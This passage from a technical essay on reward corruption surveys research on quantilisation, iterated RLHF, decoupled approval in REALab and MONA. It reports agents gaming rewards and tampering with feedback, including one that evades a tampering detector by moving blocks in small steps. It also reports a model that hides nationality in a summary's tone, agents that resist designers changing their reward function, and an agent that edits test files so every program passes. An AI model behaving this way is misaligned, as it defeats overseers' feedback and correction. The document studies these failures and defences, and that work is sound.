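| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 | 0.72 |

Quantilisation did far better than either form of Q-learning, though its results varied widely between runs. With two or four goal tiles, the results are close to what an even choice among the qualifying tiles would give, but with one goal tile they are not, at least for the two higher thresholds. No tile has a reward between 0.1 and 0.9, so the same two tiles qualify at all three thresholds and δ shouldn't affect the result. The result of 0.049 is also far below the 0.4 that the formula guarantees for two qualifying tiles, which suggests that the program didn't choose evenly between them.

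The method suits problems in which corrupt options are rare and good ones are common. Everitt and colleagues note that circling in the lagoon scored only about 20% more than winning the boat race. An agent willing to give up that 20% could therefore choose from many winning policies. The method doesn't help the advertising manager, because her noise of βa² affects every budget above zero. Nearly all her options are therefore corrupt, and the bound on regret is close to 1.

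### Predicting the reward instead of sampling it

Some methods add a learned reward estimate to a model-free learner. In *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict rewards and updated the critic with its predictions instead of the sampled rewards. If a table replaces the network, the prediction is the average of the N rewards received so far for the same step. This average has 1/N of the variance of a single reward, but it still converges to r + b.

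Romoff and colleagues tested the method with PPO on four simulated robots. Without noise, it lowered performance by an average of 8% compared with the better of two baselines. With normally distributed noise, the average gain rose from 29% at a standard deviation of 0.1 to 176% at 0.4. When they replaced 40% of rewards with random numbers between −1 and 1, the average gain was 557%, but one robot gained 2,044% and the other three averaged 62%.

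None of this noise could change which policy is best. The normally distributed noise averages to zero. Replacing 40% of rewards with numbers that average to zero multiplies every expected reward by 0.6, which preserves the ranking of policies. The experiments therefore support using an estimator to counter variance, but they do not test it against a bias that favours some actions.

The estimator doesn't remove the hot stove effect either, because it gets no new rewards from an action that the agent has abandoned.

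### Training the reward network alongside the policy

*Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) studies agents whose reward comes from a network that learns at the same time as the policy. In one task, the agent moves a small window across a cluttered image containing a digit, and a classifier predicts the digit from what the window has shown. The agent receives more reward when the classifier gives the correct digit a higher probability.

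The classifier is inaccurate at first, so its rewards are a poor guide to where the agent should look. The agent then looks in uninformative places, which gives the classifier little to learn from.

Let q be the probability that the classifier gives the correct digit, p the probability that an ideal classifier would give it after seeing the same parts of the image, and p₀ the probability before seeing anything (0.1 for ten equally likely digits). A common choice of reward is ln q − ln p₀. Its noise is

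ε = ln q − ln p

Li, Zhao and colleagues assume that q − p averages to zero, and found this roughly true on the digit task, using a fully trained classifier in place of the ideal one. But the logarithm is curved, so errors that cancel in q don't cancel in ln q. The resulting reward bias depends on p, and therefore on where the agent looked. If p is 0.2 and q is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, the average noise is −0.14. If p is 0.8 and q is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.9, it is only −0.01.

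They replace the logarithm with a straight line and set negative values to zero:

R = max(q − p₀, 0)

Under their assumption, this reward would have no bias without the cut-off at zero, which introduces a small one. If the agent has seen nothing useful, so that p = p₀ = 0.1, and q is 0.05 or 0.15, the rewards are 0 and 0.05, which average 0.025 instead of 0. But the cut-off also removes negative rewards, which an ideal classifier would seldom give.

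With the new reward, agents learned faster and got better final results on the digit task and on a task where a robot counts partly hidden objects. On a third task, where the agent had to learn up to 128 distinguishable skills, the new reward did far better than the logarithmic reward and about as well as a more complicated method with several classifiers. When Li, Zhao and colleagues gave the digit-recognition agent a fully trained classifier, the reward formulas performed about equally. This supports their explanation that the new formula helps by reducing noise.

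The classifier in this loop trains on correct labels, which come from outside the agent's rewards. As the classifier improves, q moves towards p and the noise shrinks. Li, Zhao and colleagues didn't test the formula on language models trained from human preferences, where the labels may be wrong.

### Refreshing a reward model on the policy's own outputs

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answers higher scores. A language model then learns to produce answers that score higher. As the language model changes, its answers become less like the ones people compared, and the scores become less reliable. One possible remedy is to retrain the reward model on the latest answers.

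Fresh data alone didn't help the advertising manager, because her new records contained the same kind of error as the old ones. Refreshing a reward model can remove a bias only if the new labels are more accurate than the old scores.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied a case with accurate labels. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human judges, and its scores counted as the truth. In each of four rounds, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions, the large model compared the answers, and a new, much smaller reward model, usually with 70 million parameters, was trained on the results.

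Policies that had moved far from their starting point had negative true scores after one round but positive ones after four. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small gap between learned and true scores remained with every design. Keeping the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones.

Restarting the policy from its original version in each round was also the most reliable. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, it didn't recover from earlier exploitation, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. So a better reward model doesn't necessarily undo what the policy learned from a worse one.

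The next experiment used much weaker labels. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to write replies as a clinical counsellor, using a reward model that had learned from psychologists' preferences. The reward model's scores kept rising during training, but the language model's result on a separate counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the end. By then, about 60% of replies began with "Okay", compared with almost none at the start.

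The researchers used a list of bad habits that the reward model seemed to reward to build about 15,000 new training pairs from the policy's own replies. In each pair, the preferred reply showed none of the habits and scored in the top quarter under the old reward model, while the other reply showed at least one habit. When the policy was trained on the new reward model built with these pairs, benchmark results again rose and then fell, this time mostly because of different habits.

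The way the pairs were chosen may explain part of this failure. A reply could be the preferred one only if the old model had scored it highly, so any of that model's errors that weren't on the list could enter the new labels as if they were human preferences. The experiment doesn't show what 15,000 new judgements from psychologists would have achieved.

Baldo and colleagues had more success when they left the reward model alone and subtracted penalties during training. Every five steps, a second language model looked for new habits in highly scored replies and could add one to a list. A third model checked each reply against the list, and each habit it found lowered the policy's reward by 0.5 points. With these penalties, the benchmark result peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. The penalties act as a separate estimate of b that uses the other language models' judgement as outside evidence,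 though they can only correct for a habit after it has appeared.

Video generation gives a faster example. In *CoRe*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a video generator against a fixed reward model. Over 1,000 steps, the average reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74 while a measure of motion in the videos fell from 68 to 28. They then refitted the reward model continually, using real videos and the generator's latest output. In one such run, average quality fell from 82.0 at step 350 to 71.9 at step 450. A lower learning rate delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

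The full method also stops rewarding a generated video once its score matches that of a real video for the same prompt, and it pulls the features of generated videos towards those of real ones. This version scored 84.1 at step 600, compared with 81.4 before training. Real videos therefore supply information through both the reward model's training data and the generator's objective.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other and settle on a new, less visible form of exploitation. This would be much like an equilibrium in Esponda and Pouzo's sense, because the policy would be optimal under a reward model that fits the policy's own outputs.

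### Planning with the current reward function

A model of the environment does help when the danger is that an agent will alter its own reward function. Suppose a robot can edit the program that computes its rewards so that every state scores 1. Over ten steps, it would receive a total reward of 10 if it edited the program and then did nothing, but 8 if it baked cakes at 0.8 each. An agent that maximises the rewards it will receive would therefore edit the program.

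*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes a model-based agent that simulates the states each plan would lead to and scores them with its current reward function, or with the one it had at the start. The current function gives an idle robot zero, so the edit is now worth 0 and baking is still worth 8. A model-free learner can't make this comparison, because it learns only from the rewards that arrive after the edit.

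*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes two versions of such an agent. The first takes into account that a changed reward function would change its later actions, so it has a reason to protect the current function, even from its designers. In one example, the initial reward function favours gathering rocks. The optimal agent avoids the user, who might change that function, and keeps gathering rocks. The second version ignores the effect of later changes to its reward function when it plans, so it doesn't have this reason to resist them.

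Both versions need a model that predicts states accurately and access to the reward function itself, not just a record of past rewards. The reward function must also be correct. If the robot's reward function is "whatever the sensor reads", a plan that ends in the shower still scores the maximum. A planner that used the boat game's points as its reward function would still circle in the lagoon.

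## What changes when feedback is collected separately from the action?

Decoupled feedback is information about a state or action other than the agent's current one. A robot that learns from ordinary rewards can learn the value of showering only by standing in the shower, where its sensor fails. If it could receive feedback about showering while it stood in the kitchen, the water wouldn't affect that feedback.

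### Asking about one state from another

Everitt and colleagues formalise the idea by changing what the agent observes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in state s gets a reading of the reward for s. In their decoupled version, it gets a reading for a randomly drawn state, which may not be s. A corrupt state can falsify any reading the agent receives there, but not readings it receives elsewhere.

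Suppose there are two states, each worth 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one of them is corrupt. In each state, it gets readings for both states, and both times the readings are 0 for the first and 1 for the second. If either value were wrong, both states would have to be corrupt, so the agent can believe the readings. An ordinary learner gets a reading for a state only while in that state. It would also read 0 for the first and 1 for the second, but either reading could be false, though not both.

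The general result allows up to q corrupt states. The agent can learn the true reward of every state in a finite expected time if, for each one, at least one of these conditions holds:

- The agent can observe its reward from a state that is known to be safe.
- The agent can observe its reward from more than 2q states.

The second condition works by majority vote. If two states are corrupt and a reward can be observed from five states, at least three of the observations are correct, and correct observations always agree. An ordinary learner can observe each reward from only one state, so without safe states it meets the condition only if q is zero.

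In the previous section, an agent that maximised its expected true reward could do almost as badly as possible when two readings were corrupt. With decoupled feedback that meets these conditions, the agent's average regret per step falls to zero in the long run. The proof uses a random walk to collect the readings, so its upper bound on learning time is very loose. For 10 states at most 3 steps apart, with 4 actions, the bound is about 49 million steps.

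Everitt and colleagues consider several sources that might provide such feedback. A supervisor could evaluate any situation while the robot is back in the laboratory, and stories describe situations far from where the robot hears them. Watching an expert is less reliable, because the expert's choices reveal only the relative value of the states the expert can reach. In their example, an agent misreads a person's actions in one state, concludes that the person prefers that state, and stays there.

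Majority voting also assumes that the error comes from the agent's senses at a particular place. A supervisor who misjudges showering will give the same wrong answer in every room, so voting won't correct it.

### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) applies the idea to actions. An evaluator gives each action an approval score, which should be higher for actions that are better in the long run, so the agent can set γ = 0 and choose the action with the highest approval.

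Approval alone doesn't prevent tampering. If an action both earns approval and alters the score as it arrives, the agent will credit the alteration to that action. Uesato and colleagues therefore separate the action that the agent takes from the one it asks about. Their policy-gradient version repeats four steps:

1. In state s, the agent draws an action a from its policy π and takes it.
2. It independently draws another action k from the same policy and asks the evaluator about k.
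3. The evaluator's approval is d(s,k), but the agent receives D, which includes any corruption that a has caused.
4. The agent changes its policy parameters h to make k more or less likely: h ← h + α · D · ∇ ln π(k|s).

If the agent always asked about the action it took, this would be an ordinary policy-gradient method.

### Why the corruption cancels

Uesato and colleagues assume that corruption adds the same amount to every answer the agent could have received at that moment. The amount c(s′) can depend on the state s′ that the action led to, but not on the query:

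D = d(s,k) + c(s′)

The average update then has two parts:

E[D · ∇ ln π(k|s)] = E[d(s,k) · ∇ ln π(k|s)] + E[c(s′)] · E[∇ ln π(k|s)]

The agent draws a and k independently, so the corruption carries no information about the query, and the last term is a product of two averages. The second average is always zero because a policy's probabilities add up to 1, so any parameter change that makes some actions more likely must make others less likely by the same total. The corruption therefore drops out, and the average update is the same as it would be with uncorrupted approval.

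For example, suppose an honest action merits an approval of 1 and a tampering action merits 0, but tampering adds 2 to whatever approval the agent receives.

| Action taken | Action asked about | True approval | Reported approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 1 | 1 |
| Honest | Tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Tampering | Honest | 1 | 3 |
| Tampering | Tampering | 0 | 2 |

An ordinary learner sees only the first and last rows, so it compares 1 for honesty with 2 for tampering and learns to tamper. If a decoupled learner takes each action half the time, all four rows are equally common. The feedback it receives averages 2 for honesty and 1 for tampering, so it learns to be honest. If it tampers only 10% of the time, the averages fall to 1.2 and 0.2, but the gap is still 1, as it is for any rate of tampering.

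The corruption makes learning noisier. Suppose the policy has one parameter, the log-odds of acting honestly, currently zero. An answer about honesty raises it by α/2 times the reported approval, and an answer about tampering lowers it by α/2 times the reported approval. In units of α, the movements for the four rows are 0.5, 0, 1.5 and −1, which average 0.25. Without corruption they would be 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0, so corruption leaves the average unchanged but makes the variance 13 times as large. Decoupling therefore replaces a bias with noise that averages to zero and fades as the agent tampers less.

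### The Q-learning version

Uesato and colleagues also give a Q-learning version, which keeps a table of approval estimates and updates the entry for the action it asked about. Independent draws are not enough here because the policy changes during training, and this confounds the action taken with the action asked about. When the policy favours tampering, the agent both tampers more and asks about tampering more, so corrupted answers accumulate in the table entry for tampering.

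Suppose tampering adds 10 to the feedback, and the true approvals are still 1 for honesty and 0 for tampering. For half of its training the agent picks tampering 90% of the time, both when it acts and when it asks, and for the other half it picks honesty 90% of the time. Most of its questions about tampering then come from the half in which it tampers a lot, so the corruption adds an average of 8.2 to the feedback on tampering and only 1.8 to the feedback on honesty. Simply averaging the feedback on each action would give 8.2 for tampering and 2.8 for honesty.

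The remedy is to divide the learning rate by the probability of asking that question. Both halves of training then count equally towards each entry, so the corruption adds 5 to both averages, which become 5 for tampering and 6 for honesty. Uesato and colleagues prove that, with this correction, the difference between any two table entries converges to the true difference in approval.

The correction was tested on a two-action problem with these numbers, in 100 runs with random starting values. The corrected version favoured honesty for more than 80% of the steps in 98 runs, compared with 15 without the correction and none when the agent asked about the action it took. The policy-gradient version, which doesn't store averages from earlier policies and needs no such correction, met the same standard in 95 runs.

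The corrected algorithm also keeps a minimum probability of requesting feedback on each action, even after it has almost stopped taking some of them. This lets it revise a low estimate without taking the action again, as an ordinary learner would have to.

### Experiments in REALab

The main experiments used REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world in which the feedback passes through physical objects. The distance between two blocks represents the number sent to the agent, and the agent can change that number by pushing or carrying a block. In the Unlock Door task, small apples are worth 1 each and a large apple behind a door is worth 10. Standing on a sensor opens the door, and eating the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first.

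The evaluator was a network trained beforehand on the true rewards, and it was not designed to recognise or punish tampering. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the number sent and the number received ever differed by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
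| Q-learning from approval of the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled Q-learning, uncorrected | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled Q-learning, corrected | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient from approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with true rewards sent securely | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its result gives a baseline for accidental contact. The decoupled policy-gradient agent matched that baseline.

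Most of the improvement over ordinary learning came from learning from approval with γ = 0, which cut the policy-gradient agent's tampering from 78% to 18%. Decoupling then cut it to 6%. An agent with γ = 0 has no incentive to walk towards the blocks for later rewards, but it still grabbed them when its route to the apples passed close by. Decoupling removed this opportunistic tampering. It raised the policy-gradient agent's return by only 0.3, which is within the variation of up to 1 between runs, and the Q-learning agent's return by 2.4.

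The detector was another network, trained to recognise tampering. It caught every episode with tampering by an ordinary agent it had not seen before. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move the two blocks alternately in small steps, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. A decoupled agent has less to gain from evading the detector, because undetected tampering doesn't favour the tampering action.

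In a second task, where agents had to collect good objects and avoid bad ones, decoupling brought no clear benefit. The evaluator had learned to disapprove of tampering, and every approval-based agent tampered in only 1% to 3% of episodes. A third test used 1,000 randomly generated problems with 10 states and 4 actions. The decoupled policy-gradient agent reached at least 80% of the evaluator's own return in all of them, while the version that asked for feedback on the action it took did so in 35%.

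Uesato and colleagues also sent demonstrations through the blocks, with each recommended action written as a number. Agents that imitated these demonstrations earned between a quarter and a half of what they earned with secure demonstrations. Accidentally moving a block could shift every later number by a constant, which changes the recommended actions but leaves the differences between approval scores unchanged.

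### Corruption aimed at particular questions

The proof fails if tampering changes the answers to some questions more than others. Uesato and colleagues call an action self-aggrandising if it raises the reported approval for that action in particular. They consider their assumption too strong for many real settings, and say that even REALab doesn't satisfy it.

In the two-action example, let p be the fraction of the time the agent tampers. The table gives the average answer to each question under four kinds of corruption.

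| What tampering does | Average answer about honesty | Average answer about tampering | Honesty looks better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 2 to every answer | 1 + 2p | 2p | always |
| Replaces every answer with 2 | 1 + p | 2p | p is below 1 |
| Swaps 0 and 1 | 1 − p | p | p is below ½ |
| Adds 2 only to answers about tampering | 1 | 2p | p is below ½ |

A sensor stuck at its maximum, like the robot's in the shower, is an example of the second row. It breaks the assumption, but decoupling still pushes the agent towards honesty, because answers that arrive while the sensor is stuck contain no information and the rest are correct. The push gets weaker as p rises, and an agent that always tampers learns nothing.

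In the last two rows, the result depends on how often the agent tampers at the start. An agent that starts at 40% will tend to become honest, while one that starts at 60% will tend to tamper more. A larger self-aggrandising bonus shrinks the safe range. If tampering adds 20 to answers about itself, honesty looks better only when p is below 5%. Uesato and colleagues suggest that decoupling may still work if self-aggrandising actions are rare enough, but they leave a proof to future work.

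They also describe a personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction. If the assistant makes the user rate everything more generously, the effect cancels. But if it persuades the user that flattery is good service, the ratings for flattery rise more than the others, and decoupling won't remove the difference.

### What the evaluator has to know

Most environments don't provide decoupled feedback on their own. The advertising manager can't tell from a month's sales how a different budget would have done. Someone has to predict what would have happened, and any errors in that prediction become part of the feedback the learner trains on.

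Approval must also account for long-term consequences, because an agent with γ = 0 ignores them. These consequences are hard to judge for small movements of a robot's joints and easier to judge for larger choices, such as which room to clean next. But a larger choice gives the agent more opportunity to tamper with the feedback within a single action, so decoupling matters more.

The evaluator should also judge an action by what this agent will do next. A shortcut along a ledge may be the best route for an agent that never slips but the worst for a beginner. The evaluator in REALab instead scored actions as if the best possible behaviour would follow. Uesato and colleagues say the scores should ideally reflect the current policy, but people might find it unnatural to keep adjusting them as the policy changes.

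Another obstacle is the number of answers the agents need. Most of them trained for about 100 million steps, and a person giving one answer per second without a break would need more than three years to supply an answer for each step. Uesato and colleagues point to other approval-based methods with which agents learned simple games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, but they didn't combine those methods with decoupling.

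### A model-free learner with better data

Both decoupled algorithms are model-free. They don't predict the next state or estimate which actions corrupt the feedback, yet they can succeed where a planner fails. In the earlier example, actions A and B had true rewards of 1.0 and 0.8, and a bias of 0.3 on B made the planner rank B above A. Suppose the bias comes from taking B, and the learner takes each action half the time but chooses which one to ask about independently. The bias then adds 0.15 to both averages, giving 1.15 for A and 0.95 for B, so a simple table of averages ranks them correctly.

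The limit therefore depends on how the designer collects the data, not on whether the learner has a model. Even with a model, a learner can't separate reward from bias if the data contain only their sum. If the bias is unrelated to the question, the learner can find the best action without a model, but then the evaluator, rather than the learner, needs a model of the world good enough to judge actions that nobody took.

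### Language models

No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a language model with decoupled approval. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is the closest test. Its method trains each step only on that step's own reward, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The overseer must not base this judgement on what happened afterwards.

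MONA collects feedback on the action the agent took, so it resembles the REALab approval agents without decoupling. It removes the agent's incentive to set up a false reward for later, but an action can still inflate its own approval.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. In one task, the model wrote test cases for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. The model trained this way got a higher observed reward than the one trained with MONA, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests.

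In another task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve it from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more favourably for some applicants than for others. With MONA, nationality had no effect on its decisions.

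A variation on this task shows that separating the feedback from the learner's own later behaviour isn't always enough. Farquhar and colleagues passed each summary to a frozen copy of the model and used the reward for the copy's decision as approval. The learner couldn't coordinate with its future self, but it learned to influence the frozen copy through the summary's tone, and nationality affected the decisions again. The researchers describe this setup as conceptually related to decoupled approval, but it lacks the independent query because the approval for a summary still depends on that summary's effects.

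*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced another of the MONA experiments, a grid world in which an agent can block a camera to collect a reward twice. It also replaced the ideal overseer with a learned one. In a pilot run, the agent didn't return to blocking the camera, but its training was too weak for it to do the task well.

Decoupling would not help with many errors in language-model training, because the text itself causes them. The grader described earlier, which favoured a certain opening, would still accept a wrong answer with that opening, even if the trainer had it grade an answer the model didn't give. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) studies a related problem in RLHF, in which a model gives two kinds of response to certain prompts and the reward model scores the biased kind higher. The extra score depends on the response itself, so it would be there whether or not the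 model had given that response.

The paper proposes testing for such cases by checking whether a model's responses to a prompt fall into separate clusters with different rewards. At a significance level of 0.01, the test flagged 50 prompts for the tampering model and two for an ordinary one. The most common pair of words in the flagged prompts was "can you", which triggered the biased responses.

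Decoupling is better suited to agents that can change the grading process. Suppose a programming agent edits the test files so that every program passes. If the trainer used those files to grade a program the agent had sampled independently, good and bad programs would all pass, and the edit would earn no advantage. A designer who knows which files to protect could get the same benefit more easily by restoring clean copies before grading.
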